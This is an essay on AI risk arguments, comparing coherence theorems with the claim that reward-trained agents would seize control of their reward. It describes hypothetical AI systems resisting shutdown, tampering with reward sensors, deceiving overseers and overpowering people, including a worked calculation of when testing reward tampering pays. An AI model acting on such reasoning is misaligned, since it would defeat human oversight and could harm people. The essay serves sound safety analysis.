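# Reward maximization instead of coherence theorems as the reason to expect dangerous goal-directed AI

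## Why would an advanced AI pursue goals at all?

In writing on AI risk, "loss of control" means that people can no longer correct an AI system or switch it off while it acts against their interests. Some researchers think this could end in human extinction, though few of them imagine a malicious AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) attributes the danger to AI systems that are very good at pursuing their goals and encounter humans as obstacles, rather than to the malice of a fictional villain.

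That account assumes the system has goals. A system is goal-directed if it chooses actions because they make some outcome more likely, and does so across varied situations. A phone's route planner is not goal-directed. It finds better routes than most drivers could, but if the phone's owner ignores the route or deletes the app, the program does nothing to get her there anyway. By contrast, a system that acts to get a parcel delivered finds another road when one closes and books a second van when the first breaks down. If a dispatcher then tries to cancel the delivery, she is also an obstacle, and whether the system works around her depends on how wide a range of situations it pursues the delivery in.

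The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom are usually cited for the argument that a capable system with almost any goal has some reason to stay switched on, hold resources and avoid interference, because these help it achieve that goal. The literature calls these instrumental goals, meaning that they serve some other goal, and Bengio and colleagues give them as their main reason for expecting AI systems that try to preserve themselves. But the argument only shows how dangerous behavior could follow from a goal the system already has, and is no reason to expect the system to have that goal in the first place.

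The simplest reason is that customers want AI that pursues goals. Bengio and colleagues describe the leading companies as intent on building agents that plan and act on their own across most of what people do. They treat agency as a matter of degree, which grows with a system's intelligence, its goal-directedness and its "affordances", meaning the range of things it is able to do. But customer demand gives reason to expect only as much goal-directedness as buyers ask for, and nobody asks for an assistant that resists cancellation. The argument for catastrophe requires goals that persist even where the designers don't want them to.

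Two lines of argument claim to explain why an advanced AI would pursue goals. One starts from the theory of rational choice, and its best-known proponents are Omohundro, Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In its strongest form, it is a coherence argument, which holds that a capable agent must act as an expected-utility maximizer because it would otherwise lose things it values. The other line starts from how engineers train AI systems, and its proponents are the machine-learning scientists Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. They argue that an agent that sets out to maximize reward has reason to take control of whatever supplies the reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) formalized that argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*.

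Another argument for expecting an advanced AI to pursue goals relies on skill alone. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* argues that the more a system's success depends on making long plans and revising them when something unexpected happens, the more consistently it will push the world toward particular states. On that view, the skill and the wanting are hardly separate properties. That may be right, but it doesn't settle what the system steers toward, and training is the natural place to look for an answer.

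### Expected utility

Offer someone a choice between 40 dollars for certain and a coin toss that pays 100 dollars or nothing. To find the expected utility of each option, attach a number to every outcome according to how much the person values it, multiply each number by the outcome's probability, and add up:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

Here $a$ is the option, $o$ runs over its possible outcomes, and $U$ is the utility function. If the person values money dollar for dollar, the toss is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, which is more than 40, so she tosses. If each extra dollar matters less to her than the one before, for example because she values a sum at its square root, the sure 40 dollars is worth about 6.3 and the toss 0.5 × 10 = 5, so she takes the 40 dollars. Both choices maximize expected utility, but for different utility functions, and the formula does not specify which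 function anyone should have.

In the argument from rational choice, theorists prove that an agent whose choices meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function $U$. They derive $U$ from the agent's choices, so no engineer has to write it into the machine.

### The reinforcement-learning loop

The argument from training rests on reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that works in the opposite direction from coherence theorems. It starts with a number, the reward, and shapes behavior to increase it.

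An agent and an environment interact in steps. At step $t$ the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation, which is what the agent sees, and a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is the rule that maps what it has observed to its next action. In present-day systems the policy is a neural network. The purest example is AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent, which no real computer could run. *Embedded Agency (2019)* describes AIXI as considering every computable environment it might be in, giving each a probability, and choosing actions that lead to high expected reward under that mixture.

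A reward now and a reward in a thousand steps both count, though usually not equally. The return from step $t$ is the discounted sum of everything still to come:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}, \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ determines how much weight an agent gives to later rewards. A reward of 1 that is discounted by $\gamma^{50}$ because of its delay adds about 0.005 to the current return if $\gamma = 0.9$, and about 0.6 if $\gamma = 0.99$. The agent with the higher $\gamma$ therefore has reason to go through a long stretch of unrewarded preparation that would not be worthwhile for the other. This is why arguments about danger concentrate on agents that plan over long horizons.

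Training then optimizes the policy for the highest possible expected return. Bengio and colleagues describe it as a search through possible policies, with the reward as feedback on each attempt.

The formula for expected return has the same shape as the formula for expected utility, with return in the place of $U$. Many researchers work from the "reward hypothesis", the claim that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a reward signal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) reports the exact conditions under which this claim holds, which Michael Bowling and co-authors worked out in 2023. A reward that depends only on the current situation, and not on the history before it, can capture a set of preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy the four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern laid down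 for expected utility, plus a fifth about how preferences carry over time. One of the four, completeness, requires a ranking of every pair of options, including pairs that many people would decline to rank, such as a walk on the beach and eating breakfast.

Although the two lines of argument share formal assumptions, the scientists who argue from training neither reject nor use the coherence argument in the works where they make their case. The discussion of reward maximization in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* does not use the theorems, and it cites Omohundro with approval on instrumental goals. Cohen's essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, starts from six assumptions about an agent that plans over the long term toward a goal in an unknown environment, not from axioms of preference.

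The argument from reward maximization does not need coherence theorems. Someone who doubts the theorems' axioms may have a good objection to using reward to express human purposes, but that objection does not affect this argument. Developers who train a system on a reward have already written a function that scores its behavior, whether or not the scores capture what anyone wanted, so nobody has to prove that the system's choices fit a function. The argument's proponents must still show that the trained system aims at what the function measures.

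### How developers make a language-model assistant

An agent like AIXI, or a program that learns chess by playing, fits the loop exactly. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude fit it only partly, because only some stages of their training involve reward.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The network is trained to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a passage. Its parameters are adjusted to make the actual continuation more probable, and this is repeated over an enormous collection of human writing. Bengio and colleagues note that this seems to involve no explicit notion of reward maximization. The network may still acquire goals, because the people who wrote the text had goals, and a network that can continue the writing of any of them can also continue the writing of someone who schemes or refuses to be shut down. They treat this as a separate source of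 misaligned behavior. Neither the coherence theorems nor the argument about reward describes it.

In the next stage, the developers train the model on human preferences. People compare or rate its answers, and a second network learns to predict those ratings. This network serves as the grader, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model toward answers that the grader scores highly. The reward at this stage is a prediction of what a human rater would like, which is close to, but not the same as, what the developers want.

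The next stage is reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a grader can check mechanically, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a programming task with a set of tests. The observation is the task description, the text the model has written so far, and any output from its tools. The action is the next piece of text, which may be a command that runs on a computer. The reward typically arrives once, at the end, when the tests pass or fail, so the return for the whole attempt is more or less that one score. The model makes many attempts at each task, and the training algorithm makes the kinds of text that led to high scores more likely and other kinds less likely.

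Different developers combine and repeat these stages in different ways. The checkable tasks matter most for the argument from training because they can be long, they let the model act on a computer, and the reward depends only on what the grader was written to check. If the tests pass, the model gets the same reward whether the program works or the model found a way around the tests.

### What training maximizes and what the system pursues

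Three things can come apart here: what the designers want, what the reward measures, and what the trained system tries to bring about.

The first gap, between what a designer wants and the reward, exists even in theory. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues prove that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward of the standard kind. In one of their examples, there are two states and two actions, and the designer accepts any policy that takes a different action in each state. If a reward makes both of these policies optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, so the policies that take the same action in both states are optimal too, even though the designer does not accept them.

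The usual vocabulary obscures the gap between the reward and the system's own goal. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan quote the field's standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, where a reinforcement-learning agent is "always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives." This is a fair description of the training algorithm, which changes the policy in whatever direction raises the expected return, but it is a conjecture about the network that training produces. Bengio and colleagues describe a well-known counterexample. Researchers trained an agent on a video game and rewarded it only for collecting a coin, which always sat at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level as before. The reward had correctly captured what the researchers wanted, but the agent had learned a different goal that earned the same reward throughout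 training.

Cohen grants that if the only way to earn reward is to win at chess, a program that tries to win at chess will collect reward at a superhuman rate without trying to collect reward. He thinks this does not hold for agents that must do well in many unfamiliar settings, where they have to work out from the reward itself what counts as success. Bengio and colleagues go further and hold that a trained agent keeps trying to maximize the rewards its training led it to expect, even if it receives no reward once it is in use.

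A system that has learned the wrong goal may still be dangerous. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Russell and colleagues (2024) argue that long-term planning agents in general, not only reinforcement-learning agents, have an incentive to deceive people and thwart their control, whatever their goal. But the argument that a system will seize the source of its reward requires the system to be pursuing reward, or something very close to it. The fact that training maximized reward does not establish that the system pursues it.

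## What do coherence arguments prove about AI goals?

The coherence argument seems to avoid the difficulty about training, because its premises concern only the agent's choices and not how anyone built the system. If the argument worked, it would apply to any sufficiently capable AI, including one whose learned goal has nothing to do with its reward.

### Four axioms and a money pump

Von Neumann and Morgenstern studied an agent that chooses between lotteries, meaning options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. They proved that the agent chooses as if it maximized expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

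- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 30 percent chance of X to a 30 percent chance of Y when the other 70 percent brings the same thing in both cases. The same goes for any other percentage.
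- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers a gamble between X and Z to a certain Y when X is likely enough, and prefers the certain Y when X is unlikely enough. No outcome is so terrible that the agent would refuse even the tiniest risk of it.

The theorem gives no reason to think an AI would satisfy these axioms. Proponents use money pumps to argue that it would. A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent poorer, gaining nothing in return.

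The simplest coherence argument is against circular preferences. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) describes an agent that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, a quince to an apple, and any fruit to none. Suppose it starts with an apple and a dollar, and will pay one cent to act on any of these preferences.

| Trade | The agent gives up | The agent receives | Money left |
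|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | apple and 1 cent | quince | 99 cents |
| 2 | quince and 1 cent | pear | 98 cents |
| 3 | pear and 1 cent | apple | 97 cents |

The agent accepted each trade because it preferred what it was offered, but it now has the apple it started with and three cents less. After 33 rounds it has an apple and one cent. It could have spent the money on fruit, which it wants, so it has lost out by its own standards. It has followed a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy does better in a respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Here, that other strategy is refusing to trade.

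Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) uses a similar trick against violations of independence. It relies on a choice problem known as the Allais paradox. Most subjects prefer a certain million dollars to a 90 percent chance of five million. When experimenters ask a separate group to choose between a 50 percent chance of one million and a 45 percent chance of five million, most prefer the five million. No utility function yields both preferences. If the utility of getting nothing is 0, they require

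$$U(1\text{M}) > 0.9\,U(5\text{M}) \quad\text{and}\quad 0.45\,U(5\text{M}) > 0.5\,U(1\text{M}),$$

and doubling both sides of the right-hand inequality gives $0.9\,U(5\text{M}) > U(1\text{M})$, which contradicts the one on the left.

To show how this can lose money, Yudkowsky imagines a switch with two settings, A for a certain million and B for a 90 percent chance of five million. The switch starts at A, and a coin toss will decide whether the person gets to play. Before the toss, A gives him a 50 percent chance of one million and B gives him a 45 percent chance of five million, so he pays a cent to move the switch to B. If he wins the toss, A gives him a certain million and B gives him a 90 percent chance of five million, so he pays another cent to move it back. He ends up with two cents less than if he had left the switch alone. If he loses the toss, he has still paid the first cent.

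### From avoiding losses to catastrophe

Yudkowsky concedes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. He argues that if humans cannot catch a powerful AI spending resources only to end up where it started, then as far as they can tell it has consistent probabilities and utilities, even if an observer more capable than the AI could find flaws.

Yudkowsky (2016) applied coherence arguments to machines in *The AI Alignment Problem*, a talk at Stanford. According to MIRI's transcript, *AI Alignment*, he argued that any agent advanced enough to have shed its self-defeating habits will behave as if it had a utility function. He took this to justify describing future agents by their utility functions "rather than framing our discussion in terms of Q-learning", a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. He therefore used coherence as a reason to set aside the details of training.

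Yudkowsky introduced the danger with the example of a robot whose utility is 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The robot can never do enough, because it can always make a full cauldron slightly more probable. It pours in more water than anyone wanted and builds other machines to keep the cauldron full in case someone suspends the robot. He then generalized to any goal compact enough for an agent to evaluate over the world, such as making paperclips or diamonds. He argued that an agent good at finding actions that lead to such a goal will acquire resources and computing power and avoid being shut off.

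The cauldron example assumes that the robot's utility depends on the state of the world, but the money pumps do not support this assumption. Yudkowsky himself wrote that coherence does not determine what an agent values. It does not even establish that the agent has a utility function in its head. He described a hospital administrator with a fixed budget who saves as many lives as possible. The administrator's spending will fit some consistent price per life, apart from complications with very large items, but he may find the idea of such a price repugnant and never think of one. The price is an observer's description of his choices, and it fits them because he already wanted to save lives.

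### Any behavior maximizes some utility function

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that this gap breaks the inference. His argument rests on a short construction. Take any policy at all, and let $h$ be the whole history of what has happened so far. Define

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the policy would take action } a \text{ after history } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

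At every step, the agent earns 1 for doing what it was going to do anyway. No other policy earns more, so the agent maximizes this function perfectly. (If a run can end early, the function has to stay at 0 after the first departure from the policy, or else the agent might gain by departing once to prolong the run.)

Shah's standard example is a robot that twitches, which one can picture as a random-number generator wired to some motors. The robot counts as an expected-utility maximizer because some utility function gives 1 to whatever it does, including breaking down at the exact moment it breaks down. But it isn't trying to do anything, so it has no goal in any ordinary sense. A robot that did try to twitch as much as possible could be dangerous, since it would have reason to prevent its own breakdown and might seize resources to do so.

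The fruit trader can also count as coherent, because a utility function over whole histories can give its highest value to the history in which the agent trades an apple around a circle and ends up three cents poorer. People have preferences of this kind. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of someone who pays to travel to Paris and pays again to come home. The airline has not exploited her, because she wanted the trip. Whether a series of trades amounts to a loss depends on what the agent cared about, which the axioms don't specify.

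Shah concluded that coherence alone cannot show that an AI is dangerous, because every possible behavior maximizes some utility function and many behaviors are harmless. He also observed that most of the coherence axioms concern probabilities. If an AI could predict the world with certainty, the axioms would require little more of it than transitive preferences. The case for danger should be just as strong in such a world, but it is hard to see how transitive preferences alone would imply human extinction.

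The axioms rule out more behavior if utility depends only on the state of the world at a given moment, such as whether a cauldron is full, and not on the history that led there. But then the argument needs a reason to expect an AI's preferences to take that form. Shah thought that people would probably build goal-directed systems, and he wanted arguments about AI risk to rest on the reasons for expecting that and not on a theorem.

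### The missing theorem

Shah granted that a highly capable agent would look like an expected-utility maximizer but denied that this tells us much. The philosopher Elliott Thornley rejected the point Shah had granted. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) noted that the whole argument depends on the premise that theorems prove an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as an expected-utility maximizer. He checked the theorems people cite for this premise and found that none of them proves it.

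| Cited result | What it establishes | Why it does not support the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems | An agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as an expected-utility maximizer | They do not concern dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent will accept bets that guarantee a loss if its degrees of belief break the rules of probability | They constrain beliefs, not preferences |
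| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | It concerns neither preferences nor losses |
| Complete class theorem | A policy avoids domination if and only if it maximizes expected utility under some assignment of probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences from the start |

Money pumps do concern losses, but they are not theorems, because they rely on assumptions about how an agent will act when offered a series of trades. Yudkowsky had made a similar concession in a footnote, where he described his demonstrations as intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist. He named the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem as the real argument. A review of *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* complains that most critics know only the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which the reviewer hardly counts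 as a coherence theorem. This complaint does not apply to Thornley, who also covers Wald's theorem.

Thornley's main target is completeness. In his example, someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album might prefer neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it, just as it would with one of two identical piles of cash. But the extra dollar may make no difference to her. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent with even one such gap violates completeness and cannot count as an expected-utility maximizer.

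An agent with gaps in its preferences can also be money-pumped. Suppose the woman has the egg and a dollar. A trader offers her the album for both, and she may accept, since she has no preference between the two options. The trader then offers just the egg for the album, and she may accept that too. She now has the egg but not the dollar, although she could have kept both.

But this pump does not force her to lose. The fruit trader preferred every trade it made, while she could refuse either swap without acting against any preference. Thornley proposes that such an agent follow a rule of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, she keeps the album once she has given up the egg and the dollar.

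Thornley also shows that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming, and it can plan ahead. Suppose an agent turns down A and then has to choose between B and C. The rule forbids B, because the agent likes B less than A. This would force the agent to act against its preferences only if it also liked C less than B. But then it would like both remaining options less than A, and an agent that plans ahead would not have turned down A.

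The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who published a book of money-pump arguments in 2022, objected to this in the discussion under Thornley's essay. At the second choice, the egg with the dollar is no longer available, so he saw no reason for it to affect the agent's decision. Thornley answered that he was predicting how advanced AI would behave, not claiming what rationality requires. An AI could follow the rule because doing so protects it. I find nothing in Gustafsson's objection that rules this out. His money pumps for the other three axioms also all assume completeness.

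Despite Thornley's objection, the fruit pump still works against any agent whose strict preferences run in a circle. An agent with gaps in its preferences can also be thoroughly goal-directed. The woman with the egg doesn't rank the egg against the album, but she may go to great lengths to get either. Thornley has shown that a capable agent could avoid exploitation without maximizing expected utility, but whether that agent would be dangerous depends on what it wants and how hard it pursues it.

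### Pressure on agents that already have preferences

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, accepts Shah's construction but not the conclusion that many readers drew from it. She argues that it concerns what is logically possible, while risk depends on what is probable. Coherence could make some behaviors much more likely than others without ruling any of them out. She also argues that an agent isn't coherent just because an observer can invent a utility function for it. Its coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs that actually produce its behavior, and if those conflict, the agent has a reason to change them.

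Her example is an assistant bot that buys its user a gym membership for 5 dollars a week. It then agrees to pay 7 dollars for a version that adds morning classes, and after that accepts a dollar discount for evening-only access. The user now pays 6 dollars for less than he had at 5. An observer could suppose that the bot wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if the bot wants its user to have a good membership and keep his money, and weighs the two inconsistently from one offer to the next, it is failing by its own standards. The bot and its developers then have reason to fix the inconsistency, and competition from less wasteful bots adds pressure to do so.

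Grace expects that agents usually become more goal-directed when their preferences become consistent. Suppose that an agent is indifferent between a red ball and anything from ten to fifteen blue ones. When it becomes consistent, it will more likely value the red ball at about twelve blue ones than start to prefer one particular sequence of trades. It will then want roughly what it wanted before and waste less in getting it. Few agents would end up like the twitching robot unless someone deliberately built them that way.

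Grace calls these hypotheses plausible but does not claim to have established them, and she doesn't know how strong the pressure is. Humans still make the inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years, although she notes that well-designed computers have done things that took humans that long to reach through biological and cultural evolution. According to AI Impacts, the pressure changes an agent from within only if the agent can detect the inconsistency, can alter its own preferences, and is likely to lose enough for the loss to matter to it. The agent must also treat the loss as a reason to change, when it could instead infer that giving away money is good because each trade was good. The same page limits the conclusion to agents with "some minimal initial level of goal-directedness". Grace's argument is a reason to expect a system with weak or muddled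 goals to acquire sharper ones, but it does not apply to a system that starts with no preferences.

### Goals as the best prediction

In *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, Ronny Fernandez agrees with Shah that the existence of a utility function that fits a system's behavior doesn't show that the system has goals. He tries to connect utility maximization to goals by asking when such a function is a useful description. A chess program is usually easiest to predict by asking what move would help it win, while the easiest way to predict the twitching robot is to expect another twitch. Fernandez defines a system as goal-directed if the shortest computer program that predicts it treats it as an expected-utility maximizer. The robot doesn't meet this definition, because a program that modeled the world and searched for the actions that maximize Shah's function would be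 longer than one that printed "twitch" repeatedly, and would predict no better.

This definition excludes the twitching robot, and Fernandez thinks most systems that meet it would seek computing power and try to survive. Shah replied that many people's best model of their laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, yet they needn't fear it will take over the world. That is a good objection to defining goals by what a particular person finds easiest to predict, but it is weaker against the version about shortest programs, which does not depend on what the person knows. Another commenter raised a more practical problem. To find out whether the definition applies to a proposed AI, someone has to work out how the AI would behave, and could then check directly whether it would deceive people.

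Fernandez also needs the claim that most systems more intelligent than us will be of this kind. He believes it but leaves the argument for later. Without that argument, he has explained what it means for an AI to have goals but has given no reason to expect AIs to have them.

### Why would the system care about outcomes?

Some of Shah's critics think he attacked a claim nobody had made. In a review of his essay, one of them read Yudkowsky as arguing only that if an agent is goal-directed, then expected-utility maximization is the right mathematical model of it. Shah does not dispute that reading. He holds that the theorems describe how a goal-directed agent should think, and that many readers came to believe something stronger. On this interpretation, the theorems assume the goals that the argument for catastrophe needs to explain.

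Years later, in a comment under the same essay, Yudkowsky gave an explanation based on reinforcement learning, which he had set aside in the Stanford talk. He returned to an agent that trades fruit in a circle and loses a cent each time. He argued that if developers grade an AI on later outcomes, strategies that go in circles will get worse grades in almost any training environment. One can imagine an agent that places infinite value on histories full of circular trades, but training would "crush out" such preferences. He thought evolution had done the same to animals, so they mostly behave as though they had ranked desires. In his view, Shah's objection had missed the argument entirely.

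In a reply to that comment, a commenter separates the claim that an agent cares about outcomes from the claim that, if it does and is competent enough, it will seek power and resist interference. Shah's point was that the second claim needs the first. The commenter accepts that training can produce agents that care about outcomes, particularly reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. This is a prediction about what developers will do and what training will produce, and the commenter considers it a strong default expectation that no airtight theorem supports.

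The same discussion includes a counterexample, a play stock market in a classroom of teenagers who don't care about finishing with lots of fake money and only want the prices to show their favorite numbers. They will leave easy profits unclaimed without making a mistake by their own standards. Another participant answered that these students would soon run out of money, leaving the market to those who trade for profit. That may be so, but then the market makes its traders look coherent by removing those who lose money, which works only because success there is measured in money. Training measures an AI's success by reward, so circular choices count against the system only when they lower its reward.

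## Why would a reward maximizer take control of its reward?

If an AI took reward as its measure of success, it would have reason to find out where the reward comes from. Reward always arrives through some physical process, such as a person typing a score or a program writing a number to memory. An agent that can act on the world may be able to change that process and collect the reward without doing the work. This is called reward tampering, or wireheading in older texts.

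### From AIXI to a sealed room

AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent, makes no errors of reasoning, yet it would still take control of its reward. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied how ideal agents behave when they can alter their own inputs. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) cites them for the conclusion that AIXI eventually degenerates into "reward hijacking", so nobody could rely on it for their intended task. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) lists wireheading and "delusion boxes", which are devices that let an agent rewrite its own observations, among the usual reasons for criticizing reinforcement learning as inherently unsafe.

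The 2019 paper explains that reinforcement learning gets a task done only as long as doing the task brings more reward than anything else the agent could do. That stops being true if the agent can overpower people, because it could neutralize everyone who might interfere and then give itself the maximum reward for the rest of its life. Cohen and colleagues call this "just the correct way for a reward maximizer to behave". Their design removes the incentive by sealing the agent in a room with a human operator and having it maximize only the reward it receives before the door opens.

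All of this assumes that the agent tries to maximize the reward signal itself. In 2022, Cohen and colleagues explained why cleverness might lead an agent to conclude that the signal is what it should maximize, though a designer might expect a clever agent to understand that the reward stood for something else, such as a cured patient or a finished bridge.

### A message and its meaning

They treat reward as a message. People send a high reward to tell the agent that something about the world is satisfactory, and the agent has to work out what that is. It may infer that people were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself, and according to the 2022 paper, "no observation can refute that".

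Cohen explains this with a thought experiment in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He first sets aside an easier problem by supposing that people can measure exactly what they want. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1, showing how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits, and the computer passes the number to the agent as its reward. The agent has to learn from experience how its actions change the number, because nobody can program a simulation of the real world for it as they could program the rules of chess.

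Two hypotheses explain the agent's rewards. The box hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box, and the camera hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera sees. Cohen calls these the distal and proximal models, because the box is far from the agent's own computation and the camera is near it. If nothing has come between the box and the camera, both hypotheses fit every reward the agent has received.

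The agent can test the two hypotheses by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.6. It receives 1, so the box hypothesis is false. This test can't count against the camera hypothesis, because the reward does come through the camera. If the agent tampered with the wire from the camera to the computer, it would only replace the camera hypothesis with one about the wire. *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, from the University of Oxford, gives a more everyday example, in which an agent that is rewarded when a camera detects a human smile glues a photograph of a smiling person to the camera.

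Showing the agent some sheets of paper in training and telling it that those rewards don't count would not rule out a version of the camera hypothesis. The designers would have to tell it through another signal, such as a button that they press when a reward is wrong, and the hypothesis "the reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button" would fit all the data. Cohen allows that enough patches of this kind might make the hypothesis so complicated that the agent never considers it, and he would like researchers to find out whether that could work.

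Stating the goal in words may not help either. Cohen said on the podcast Hear This Idea that he had seen no convincing way to turn a sentence like "make the world better" into a program that acts on it, though he did not call it impossible. Language models now follow written instructions, but developers train them to do this partly by scoring their answers, and those scores also come from a physical process.

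Cohen therefore dislikes the term "specification gaming", because it suggests to him that a more careful designer could have specified the reward correctly. The magic box does specify the reward correctly, but the agent still holds a piece of paper in front of a camera.

### The six assumptions

An agent isn't dangerous just because it considers the camera hypothesis. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne rely on six assumptions to argue that such an agent leads to catastrophe.

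| Assumption | Its job in the argument |
|---|---|
| An advanced agent forms hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment at least as well as a person does | The agent thinks of the camera hypothesis, as people can |
| It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them | It investigates whenever the answer is worth more than the inquiry costs |
| It has no large built-in bias toward the intended goal and against the signal | It gives the camera hypothesis enough weight to be worth testing |
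| A test that separates the two hypotheses costs little, whichever of them is true | It runs the test and learns that reward follows the signal |
| If no theoretical argument could rule out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably manage it | Some way of securing the signal against people exists |
| A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in any game it is possible to win | The agent finds that way, and people fail to stop it |

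The assumption about forming hypotheses is stronger than its wording suggests. Cohen defends it with the example of an agent treating a depressed patient. The agent could hardly outdo a human therapist unless it were at least as good at working out what causes the depression and what might relieve it. A commenter on Cohen's essay pointed out that an agent could be excellent at this without pursuing reward. Cohen replied that the environment's workings include how it produces reward, so the assumption already implies an agent that deliberately models where its reward comes from. He regretted that the wording had not made this clear.

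Cohen expects this of agents in settings where, unlike in chess, reward is their only guide. An agent that plays one new video game after another, 50 times each, must use its first attempts to find out what raises the score. He thinks an agent that found this strategy useful in the games would try it elsewhere and find it useful again. The researcher Alex Turner disputes that training on reward produces agents that aim for reward.

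Cohen most readily expects the assumption about bias to fail in particular cases. A chess program can explain its rewards by supposing that the world is a chessboard and that winning earns reward. The alternative explanation has to include the planet Earth, a computer that simulates chess, and a memory cell that records who won. This is so much more complicated that a rational program would spend no time on it, and it is hard to see how the program could test it by moving pawns. But an agent that does paid work in the real world needs a detailed picture of computers, cameras and people anyway, so the camera hypothesis adds little complexity. Cohen also expects developers to build advanced agents on top of models that have already learned about the world, which would reduce the added complexity further.

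Developers could avoid the problem by giving agents small artificial worlds whose solutions are useful outside them, as with DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Cohen answers that a person has to notice which small worlds are worth solving, and a very advanced agent would be better at noticing than we are. Developers would then have little reason to keep it in a small world. This seems right about incentives, but the assumption then depends on what developers choose to build as well as on how capable agents become.

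The assumption only requires that the agent not dismiss the camera hypothesis without evidence. Cohen compares such a dismissal to dogmatism. He thinks an agent dogmatic enough to ignore this possibility would probably ignore many other reasonable ones, and would be less capable as a result.

### When is it worth finding out?

Whether an agent should test the camera hypothesis depends on how likely it thinks the hypothesis is, how much it would gain if the hypothesis were true, how much it would lose by testing, and how long it has left to benefit. A numerical example shows how these factors combine.

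An agent earns a reward of 0.6 per step by doing its job. It gives a probability of 10 percent to the hypothesis that only the signal counts, in which case it could earn 1.0 per step by controlling the signal. To find out, it would have to stop work for five steps and earn nothing. Let $H$ be its horizon, the number of steps whose reward it cares about, and ignore discounting for now. If it never tests, it expects a return of

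$$0.6H.$$

If it tests, it loses five steps. Afterwards it earns 1.0 per step with a probability of 10 percent, and goes back to earning 0.6 with a probability of 90 percent:

$$(H-5)(0.1 \times 1.0 + 0.9 \times 0.6) = 0.64(H-5).$$

Testing is better when $0.64(H-5) > 0.6H$, which simplifies to $H > 80$. An agent that cares about its next 50 steps keeps working, while an agent that cares about its next 1,000 steps runs the test, although both have the same beliefs and the same job. For either agent, taking control of the signal without testing would be worse than working, because an agent that neglected its work would earn nothing if the box hypothesis were true. Its expected reward would be only 0.1 per step.

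More generally, if the job pays $r$ per step, the signal would pay $g$ more, the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of $p$, and the test takes $c$ steps, then testing pays when

$$H > c\left(1 + \frac{r}{p\,g}\right).$$

With the other numbers unchanged, the agent's initial probability has a large effect on the horizon.

| Probability given to the camera hypothesis | Horizon beyond which testing pays |
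|---|---|
| 50 percent | 20 steps |
| 10 percent | 80 steps |
| 1 percent | 755 steps |
| One in a billion | About 7.5 billion steps |

The last row resembles a case that Cohen describes, in which an agent considers one hypothesis a billion times likelier than the other and cares only about its next five rewards. Such an agent should not test. But if the less likely hypothesis has any probability above zero, an agent that is free to choose between working and testing should test when its horizon is long enough, provided that a test exists and the agent can act on the result.

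Discounting has the same effect as a short horizon. An agent that runs forever with a discount factor $\gamma$ should test only if $0.64\gamma^5 > 0.6$, which requires $\gamma$ above about 0.987. The argument therefore doesn't apply to a very short-sighted agent. Cohen says the assumption that a test gives up little reward fails for such an agent, because an experiment takes up a larger share of the time it cares about.

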